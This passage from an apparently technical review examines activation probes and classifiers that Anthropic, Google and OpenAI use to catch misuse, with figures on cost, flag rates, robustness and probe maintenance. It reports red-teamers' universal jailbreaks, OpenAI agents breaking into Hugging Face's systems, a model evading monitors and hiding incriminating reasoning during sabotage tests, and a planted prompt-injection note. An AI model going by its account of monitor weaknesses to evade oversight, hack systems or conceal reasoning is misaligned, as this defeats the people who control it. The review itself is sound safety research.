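Suppose the probe's score is +2, the text classifier's is −4, and the system refuses when the final score is above 0. The final score is −0.7, so the answer continues. If the text classifier's score were −2, the final score would be +0.2 and the system would refuse. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the language model alone decides the doubtful cases.

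The probe has to work on unfinished answers, which makes it harder to train. A training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would push the probe to give those paragraphs a high score too. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position by

$w_t = \dfrac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$

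In an answer where 100 positions with an average score of −3 are followed by 20 with +3, the chosen value of $\tau = 1$ gives the last 20 about 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The researchers tested an earlier version of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to break the safeguards. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let fewer attacks through than a small text classifier and nearly matched the classifier made from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. It worked best when it read every layer, and about 1.4% of attacks then succeeded.

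Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. These results are good evidence for using a probe alongside a text classifier. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights were close to the best.

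Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a company statement about the paper, also claims that a probe is harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The Gemini study gives reason to doubt this, since its selected probe missed about twice as many automated red-team attacks as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### What a shadow deployment can measure

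Anthropic ran the complete system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a monitor processes live requests and the operator records its verdicts without changing what users receive. This lets the operator measure how often the monitor would interrupt users before allowing it to do so.

The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries during a month of deployment, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives it as the share of all production queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

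A flag rate also gives no information about how much harm a monitor misses. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful,

$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. One monitor flags 90 of them and 410 harmless requests. Another flags 500 harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. Both have a flag rate of 0.05%, although the second is useless.

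Reviewing unflagged traffic could reveal the difference, but it would take a lot of work. The first monitor misses ten harmful requests, or about one in every 100,000 that it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to check about 300,000 unflagged requests for a 95% chance of finding even one. Operators therefore usually estimate missed harm with prepared attacks, which may differ from what real attackers try. A shadow deployment also can't show how people would reword their requests to get around a refusal, because nobody receives one.

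### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

Anthropic's best-known efficiency figure, a 40-fold reduction in computation, is relative to the most compute-intensive of its earlier designs. That design was a single "exchange classifier", a text classifier that checks the whole answer in the context of the prompt.

| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
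|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate text classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving is about 29-fold over the previous generation and about eightfold over the cascade of two text classifiers. The eightfold figure is the best measure of the probe's contribution.

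The published figures also show where the eightfold saving comes from. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost. The second stage handled about 10% of the traffic and accounted for the rest, or 6.4 points of the 27.8. If the probe replaces the first stage at no cost and sends on only 5.5% of the traffic, the total is

$6.4 \times \dfrac{5.5}{10} \approx 3.5$

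This matches the published 3.5%, so the calculation seems to assume that the probe adds no overhead. That is reasonable for the probe's arithmetic, but it leaves out any slowdown from capturing the activations.

Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The text classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it checks, so it would take up a larger share of the total for Sonnet 4.5, the smaller model used in the shadow deployment. A capture method that slowed the model by 1% would double the reported overhead.

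The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate of its first published system, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the table gives for the previous generation. The two intermediate designs flagged slightly less traffic than the final one.

### The outcome of the red-teaming

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would produce detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's dangerous test questions, but didn't find one. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

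*Constitutional Classifiers++* calls this the strongest robustness of the systems it evaluated, but one vulnerability is too few for a reliable ranking. At the rate found for the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even if the probe had made no difference to robustness, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently. At the previous generation's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The results therefore suggest that Anthropic reduced the compute needed without a large loss of robustness, but not that the probe made the system more robust.

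Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. According to the paper, the British and American government institutes for AI security and the research group FAR.AI red-teamed versions of the system, but the main text doesn't report their results separately.

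### Google's probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini "successful" and say the probes address cyberattacks. Google's evidence is their research paper, which contains detailed laboratory results but very little about the deployment.

In its statements about the deployment, Google doesn't say which Gemini models have probes, how often the probes flag requests, what happens to a flagged request or how it defines success. The study left probes on the model's answers for future work, but the deployed version may differ from the one studied. The study's results are good evidence about the method, while the statements are evidence only that Google considered it good enough to use.

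### OpenAI's checks during an answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra have what OpenAI calls activation classifiers, which it had already announced in a preview of the card. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model. They cover cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons.

In higher-risk uses, the classifiers run while the model generates its answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore causes a delay instead of a refusal, if the second check is correct.

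The other use is to sort conversations by topic. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation concerns one of the two areas, and if it does, a language model trained for safety decisions examines it. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses both activation classifiers and text-based topic classifiers at the first stage, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second. The first stage should therefore miss fewer harmful conversations, but it also sends on more harmless ones.

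OpenAI tested the whole system on difficult examples, some adapted from real traffic and some synthetic. It reports recall, the share of harmful cases that the system caught.

| Area | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose hard examples, so real harmful requests may be easier to catch. The company doesn't give a false positive rate with these results. It also doesn't report how the system performs without its activation classifiers, so their contribution is unknown.

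OpenAI adds that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The increase could come from better detection, a stricter threshold or both, and telling which would require the number of harmless requests blocked. The company acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Repeated flags can lead to closer review of an account, restricted access or a ban.

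The safeguards worked less well in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without making it less capable. Unlike real attackers, AISI could see the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. OpenAI says it worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. This account is OpenAI's own summary of AISI's work, and the company had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

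OpenAI tested its combined safeguards against the best universal jailbreak its own automated search found. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak let Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test. With blocking on, Sol solved 10.0%, and after further changes it solved 0%. The 0% result is for an attack that OpenAI already knew about and had specifically tried to stop.

### Monitoring OpenAI's own agents

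An activation monitor can also look for harmful actions that no user has requested. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests without the cybersecurity classifiers that block harmful activity in its public services. It believes those classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe.

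OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company statement from August, describes the monitoring the company has since introduced. Activation classifiers run at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use much more computation to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system looks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

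OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That may be quick enough to interrupt a long attack, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. In August, it extended the requirement to all internal tool use by GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. The activation classifiers probably account for very little of this.

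OpenAI began monitoring outside customers' use of Astra when it released the model in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, uses significant computing power, and is similar to OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. When a developer uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead.

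Neither statement makes clear whether this external monitoring starts with activation classifiers, but the parallel with the internal system makes it likely. OpenAI is clearer about misuse by customers. Astra's safeguards against it build on those of GPT-5.6, including its activation classifiers. OpenAI reports in its system card that it kept the predecessors' safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller models in the new family.

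OpenAI has good reason to want a monitor that doesn't depend on written reasoning. It asked its models to follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

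*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), an Axios report, quotes a statement that OpenAI will need to strengthen its monitoring of such models, either by extending its checks on their reasoning or by integrating ideas "like activation monitoring". The statement presents activation monitoring as a future option, although OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that its internal monitoring already used activation classifiers as its first step. Perhaps the company wants them to do more than choose which cases to investigate. The most useful evidence for that larger role would be a test of whether they detect sabotage that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI has published no such test.

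OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the company made the claim after learning what the agents had done. An independent group could test the claim by running the monitor on recordings of the incident and of ordinary work, without knowing which was which, and counting the false alarms.

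### Rakuten's detector for personal information

Rakuten's classifier on SAE features detects personal information. Names and addresses have a recognisable form, so personal information is much easier to define than dangerous requests. Success on this task is therefore limited evidence of how well misuse monitoring works.

Nguyen and colleagues described the detector in 2025 and compared it with a language-model judge. Rakuten worked on it with Goodfire, which sells such tools and so had a commercial interest in a good result. An operator deciding whether to train a sparse autoencoder would also need a comparison with an ordinary probe.

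### Comparing the reported systems

The three large developers use activation monitors at different points and for different purposes.

| Where the monitor runs | What it looks for | When the verdict comes | What follows a flag | Type of source and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | During the answer | A text classifier checks the exchange; the system may then refuse (no effect on users in the shadow deployment) | Paper; outside red-teamers tested robustness, but Anthropic measured the flag rate and cost |
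| Gemini | Help with cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Brief statements in a paper; they cite no outside check |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Dangerous help with cybersecurity, biology or chemistry | During the answer | The service may pause the text while a second check decides | Company statement; AISI and four private groups tested the safeguards |
| OpenAI's internal training, evaluations and use of Astra | Unauthorised or destructive actions by the model | At every token, with an alert up to 30 minutes after detection | Automated investigators examine the case and may page staff | Company statement; it cites no outside check of the monitor |

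Anthropic and OpenAI both use activations to decide which cases to send to a check that takes more compute. Anthropic also gives its probe more than half the weight in the final decision.

The published figures can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitor is better. Anthropic reports how much live traffic its system flagged but not how much harm it missed in that traffic. For OpenAI's system, the missing figure is how much harmless traffic it flagged, since the company reports only how many difficult examples it caught. The companies also used different models, harms and test data. A fair comparison would require the rates of missed harm and false alarms for both systems on the same kinds of requests, using examples chosen by someone other than the developers.

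Outside red-teaming fills only part of this gap. It can reveal that a safeguard fails, as AISI's work did, but it usually tests the model's own refusals, the activation monitor and the text classifiers together. Red-teamers also can't tell from their attacks whether the monitor runs on all the traffic the company says it covers. Checking that would require the service's internal records.

None of these operators reports running an unsupervised anomaly detector on activations in live traffic. The reported systems all look for harms the developer chose in advance, though a company might use an anomaly detector without announcing it. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include sensors for detecting anomalies, but these monitor the activity of its computers, not the activations of its models.

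## Who can read a model's activations

Reading a model's activations directly requires control of the running model. Developers have that control over their own closed models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report using activation monitoring on theirs, contrary to the occasional claim that it works only for open-weight models. Anyone else has to run an open-weight model themselves or rely on someone who will share the data.

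| Who | What they can read | What they have to install | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Any layer, for all the traffic it serves | Capture code and a monitor in its own serving system | Very little |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | Any layer, for the traffic it serves | The same | The developer's account of how it trained the model |
| Customer of a commercial API | Text, and sometimes token probabilities or embeddings | Nothing inside the service, only filters for the text | That the provider's monitor works and covers the customer's requests |
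| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Possibly its own probe, on the developer's machines | That the model and records are those of the live service |
| Researcher using a hosted service | Any layer of the open models on offer, for the researcher's own prompts | A Python package | That the service runs the stated model and handles prompts properly |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can read as much of it as the developer can. Blum and colleagues provide eight kinds of places where the host can attach a monitor or change the activations. One of their applications compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds another vector at layers 15 to 23 to push the model towards refusing. API customers can't read or change activations in this way.

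A business that uses an open-weight model through someone else's API also receives only text, but it can download the same weights and run the recorded conversation through them. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors trained on activations recomputed this way did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the live ones. They used the same software, batch size and number format for both, but an outside customer may not know the provider's settings or hidden system prompt. The customer can use a replay to stop a harmful answer only if it holds the answer back until the monitor has checked it.

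An auditor of a closed model depends on the developer for access. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, it could see the classifiers' verdicts, but OpenAI doesn't mention access to activations in its account. A developer could give more access without handing over the weights. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes an interface that lets outsiders study and customise a large model while it stays on the host's machines. With such an interface, an auditor could train its own probe and compare it with the developer's.

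The auditor would still have to trust that customers use the same model and that the developer's monitor runs on live traffic. As a partial check, the auditor could send test prompts through the public service, ask for the scores the monitor recorded, and compare them with scores it computes itself.

### Hosted access for researchers

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers read the activations of open models remotely. It keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs, so researchers don't need their own copies. A researcher installs NNsight, registers with NDIF for a free key, and writes an experiment in Python. The server then runs the experiment and returns the requested activations, gradients or parameters.

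NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. The model's weights take up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, slightly more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold. NDIF therefore lets researchers develop a probe for a model that most university groups couldn't run. But it doesn't give access to closed models, and it can't monitor a company's users, because their requests go to that company's servers.

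### What an API leaves out

A customer of a closed model can still look for problems in the text it produces. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), describes two ways to do this. The customer can ask the model how confident it is, or generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. The first method works only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and the second requires paying for the extra answers.

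Some APIs also return token probabilities. The model computes these from its last layer, so they don't reveal the activations at a layer the customer chooses. An API might also list only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 residual-stream numbers there. The last layer may also not be the best one to monitor. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a source text doesn't support, and using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078.

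Probabilities can still be very useful for some questions. Oldfield and colleagues tested them on their main task, detecting whether a user's hint had changed a model's one-token answer. A model that only slightly prefers the hinted answer might well have chosen the other one without the hint. A score based on the difference in probability between the two answers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 across four models, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for monitors that used the original activations.

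In the second task, an AI agent decided whether to accept a change to a program. A note planted in the tool's output said that a human had already approved the change and told the agent to accept it. The monitor had to determine whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. For Qwen3-14B, the probability score was barely better than guessing, at 0.56, while the monitor with the original activations reached 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, the probability score reached 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference within the margin of error. A customer relying on probabilities would therefore need to test them on each task and model.

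An embedding API returns one vector for a whole text, usually from a separate model trained for search. These embeddings are different from the token vectors at the start of a transformer. The vector can be good input for a customer's own text classifier, but it doesn't record what the chat model computed.

### Reading the text with a second model

A customer can also give a closed model's text to an open model and monitor the open model's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues call the open model an observer. It processes the source passages, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. The monitor averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe uses the average to estimate whether the answer contains an unsupported statement.

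The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers from six models and tested on 2,700 others. AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the largest observer, it was 0.811 on answers from GPT-4 and between 0.842 and 0.916 on those from the four open-weight models. Only 42 of the 450 GPT-4 answers contained unsupported statements, so the 0.811 figure is uncertain. In further tests, leaving one model's answers out of the training data seemed to lower AUROC by at most about 0.02, which suggests that the probe would also work on answers from a model missing from its training data. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler mistakes.

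The probe worked much better than asking the observer directly, which gave an AUROC of 0.418 to 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt when asking directly, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The observer doesn't need to be large. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, compared seven open models as observers, the largest with 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. Their AUROC scores were all within 2.3 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

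These systems lose activation monitoring's main saving in compute, because the second model has to process the whole text. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, this took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100, while the probe took less than half a millisecond. In effect, the observer and its probe form a text classifier, which can be a good one but can detect only what another model can work out from the text.

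That is enough for unsupported statements, because whether a source supports a statement depends only on the two texts. Questions about the model itself are harder. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's next answer will be correct. Models often get the same questions right, so a probe on one model can predict another's success fairly well. To remove this effect, the researchers looked at questions where only one of the models was right.

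Among those questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions than another model's on the factual ones but not on the mathematical ones. On one of the two mathematics datasets, the other model's activations did better at most layers. A plausible reason is that any capable model's activations can indicate how hard a calculation is, while gaps in factual knowledge differ from model to model.

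Rathmayr and colleagues didn't compare their observers with the original models' own activations. For the two closed models, only OpenAI could run that comparison.

### What the original activations add

Oldfield and colleagues used a LoRA adapter as the monitor when they compared original and altered transcripts. A LoRA adapter is a set of small matrices that training adds to a model without changing its original weights. They activated the adapter only after the conversation had ended, so it couldn't affect the answer it was evaluating. Because the adapter could use every layer and token, a poor choice of layer can't explain the results.

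Researchers first checked that a monitor that reads a model's activations could detect something that exists only there. They added a random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B, with a positive or negative sign chosen at random. The monitor learned to identify the sign, but a second model that had only the text could never do this because the transcript gave no clue to it.

On ordinary behaviour, the original activations helped much less. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

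| Transcript the monitor used | Hint, range over four models | Planted note, Qwen3-14B | Planted note, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Same conversation with an extra system prompt | 0.95–0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

For Gemma-4-12B on the hint task, the original's lead over the two versions with the exact wording was small enough to be due to chance. The original activations also helped in a version of the task where the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model hadn't yet received.

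The exact wording mattered more than the original computation. This is encouraging for monitoring through a second model, because customers have the wording of their own conversations. But all these monitors used activations from the model whose behaviour they were predicting, and customers of a closed model can't access those. The study didn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by using a different model.

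### Moving a probe to another model

An ordinary probe trained on one model can't be used on another, because the same position in the two models' activation vectors has no shared meaning and the vectors may differ in length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes a way around this. The researchers run a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, through both models and describe each new request by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor.

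Let $g(x)$ be the residual-stream vectors for text $x$ from all the model's layers, joined into one long vector. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the new description is a list of $k$ angles:

$R(x) = \big[\theta(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \theta(g(x), g(a_k))\big], \qquad \theta(u,v) = \arccos\dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$

Suppose model A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new request as (1.73, 1). The angles between the request and the anchors are 30° and 60°. Model B uses three numbers, with the anchors at (0, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0) and the request at (1, 0, 1.73). The angles are again 30° and 60°, so a probe trained on model A's angles gives the same score for model B. In real models the angles match only approximately, and how well the method works depends on how close the match is.

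The researchers tested this with 300 or 600 anchors in three settings:

- **Trivia:** the probe predicted which answer the model would choose, or which answer was correct, just before the model answered.
- **Safety:** it predicted whether Llama Guard, a text classifier, would label the model's answer unsafe.
- **Mathematics:** it predicted from the first 128 tokens whether the model's solution would be correct.

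The probe used for each new model was the one that had worked best across the other models. The table shows the AUROC before and after the move.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia answer (six datasets) | 0.855–0.992 | 0.841–0.994 | 0.731–0.993 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
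| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct mathematical solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On average, the probes kept 99% of their AUROC above 0.5 for the model's choice of trivia answer, 91% for the correct answer, 88% for mathematics and 85% for safety. Safety monitoring lost the most, and the loss was larger when the threshold allowed only 10% false positives.

Some probes failed when transferred to another model. On the mathematics task, a transferred probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell to between 0.575 and 0.792 on three models from families that hadn't been used to train any of the probes. These BeaverTails estimates are very uncertain because few of the three models' answers were unsafe.

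An operator who moves a probe to a new model needs labelled examples from that model to check whether the probe still works. The transfer still saves training, and can save a lot of it when the models are closely related. On one trivia dataset, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on a Llama model with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

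The method requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it to read a closed model. Whoever runs the new model has to run the anchors through it once and then capture every layer for each request. For Llama-3.1-8B with 600 anchors, comparing one token with all of them takes about 157 million operations, or 1% of the model's own computation. An outside group could use the method to develop a probe on open models, then give it to a closed model's developer, but the developer would have to run it.

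### Maintaining a monitor after an update

Even a small update to a model can make a probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* describes a test of linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The probes came from two open models and stayed fixed as the models were updated. The test covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

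Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. After fine-tuning, about 14% of probes had an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most, partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled that information.

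A small drop in AUROC could hide a much larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The second figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate meant only one or two false alarms.

Quantization can reduce probe performance. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different number formats to train and run their probes during development, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

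The operator may be able to repair the probe without new labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into approximately the old ones, and then applies the old probe to the converted activations. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted recovering half of the lost AUROC as success. The probes for personal information recovered almost completely. The operator has to keep the old model or its saved activations until the repair is finished.

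Anchored probes may need fewer repairs than ordinary probes. *Relative Representations* reports that they held up better after quantization and fine-tuning. However, the researchers tested this on XSTest, the dataset used for the refusal probes, which updates had affected least in the larger study.

The probe is only one part of the monitor. The table lists what the operator has to check or rebuild.

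| Part | After quantization or fine-tuning | After switching to a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Capture code | Check that it still reads the intended values | Choose a layer again and adapt the code |
| Probe | Test it, then realign or retrain it if necessary | Retrain it, or transfer an anchored probe and test it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Measure its reconstruction error and recheck the features in use | Find or train a new one, then choose features again |
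| Anomaly detector | Refit it to activations from trusted requests | The same |
| Threshold | Set it again using recent harmless traffic | The same |

A sparse autoencoder needs its own check after an update, even if the model seems unaffected. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* cites earlier work in which quantization damaged features even though the model still predicted text about as well as before. Thresholds take the most data to replace, because setting one for a very low false positive rate requires thousands of new harmless requests.

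Operators should keep the text of their labelled examples as well as the activations, because they can run the text through any later model. A label such as "asks for malware" remains correct after an update, but the operator has to rerun cases with labels such as "the agent followed the planted instruction", because the new model may behave differently.

A customer who monitors a closed model through an open observer avoids most of this work. The observer changes only when the customer replaces it, so its activations stay the same for the same text. But the provider may update the closed model without notice, and the customer would then need to test whether the probe still works on the updated model's output.
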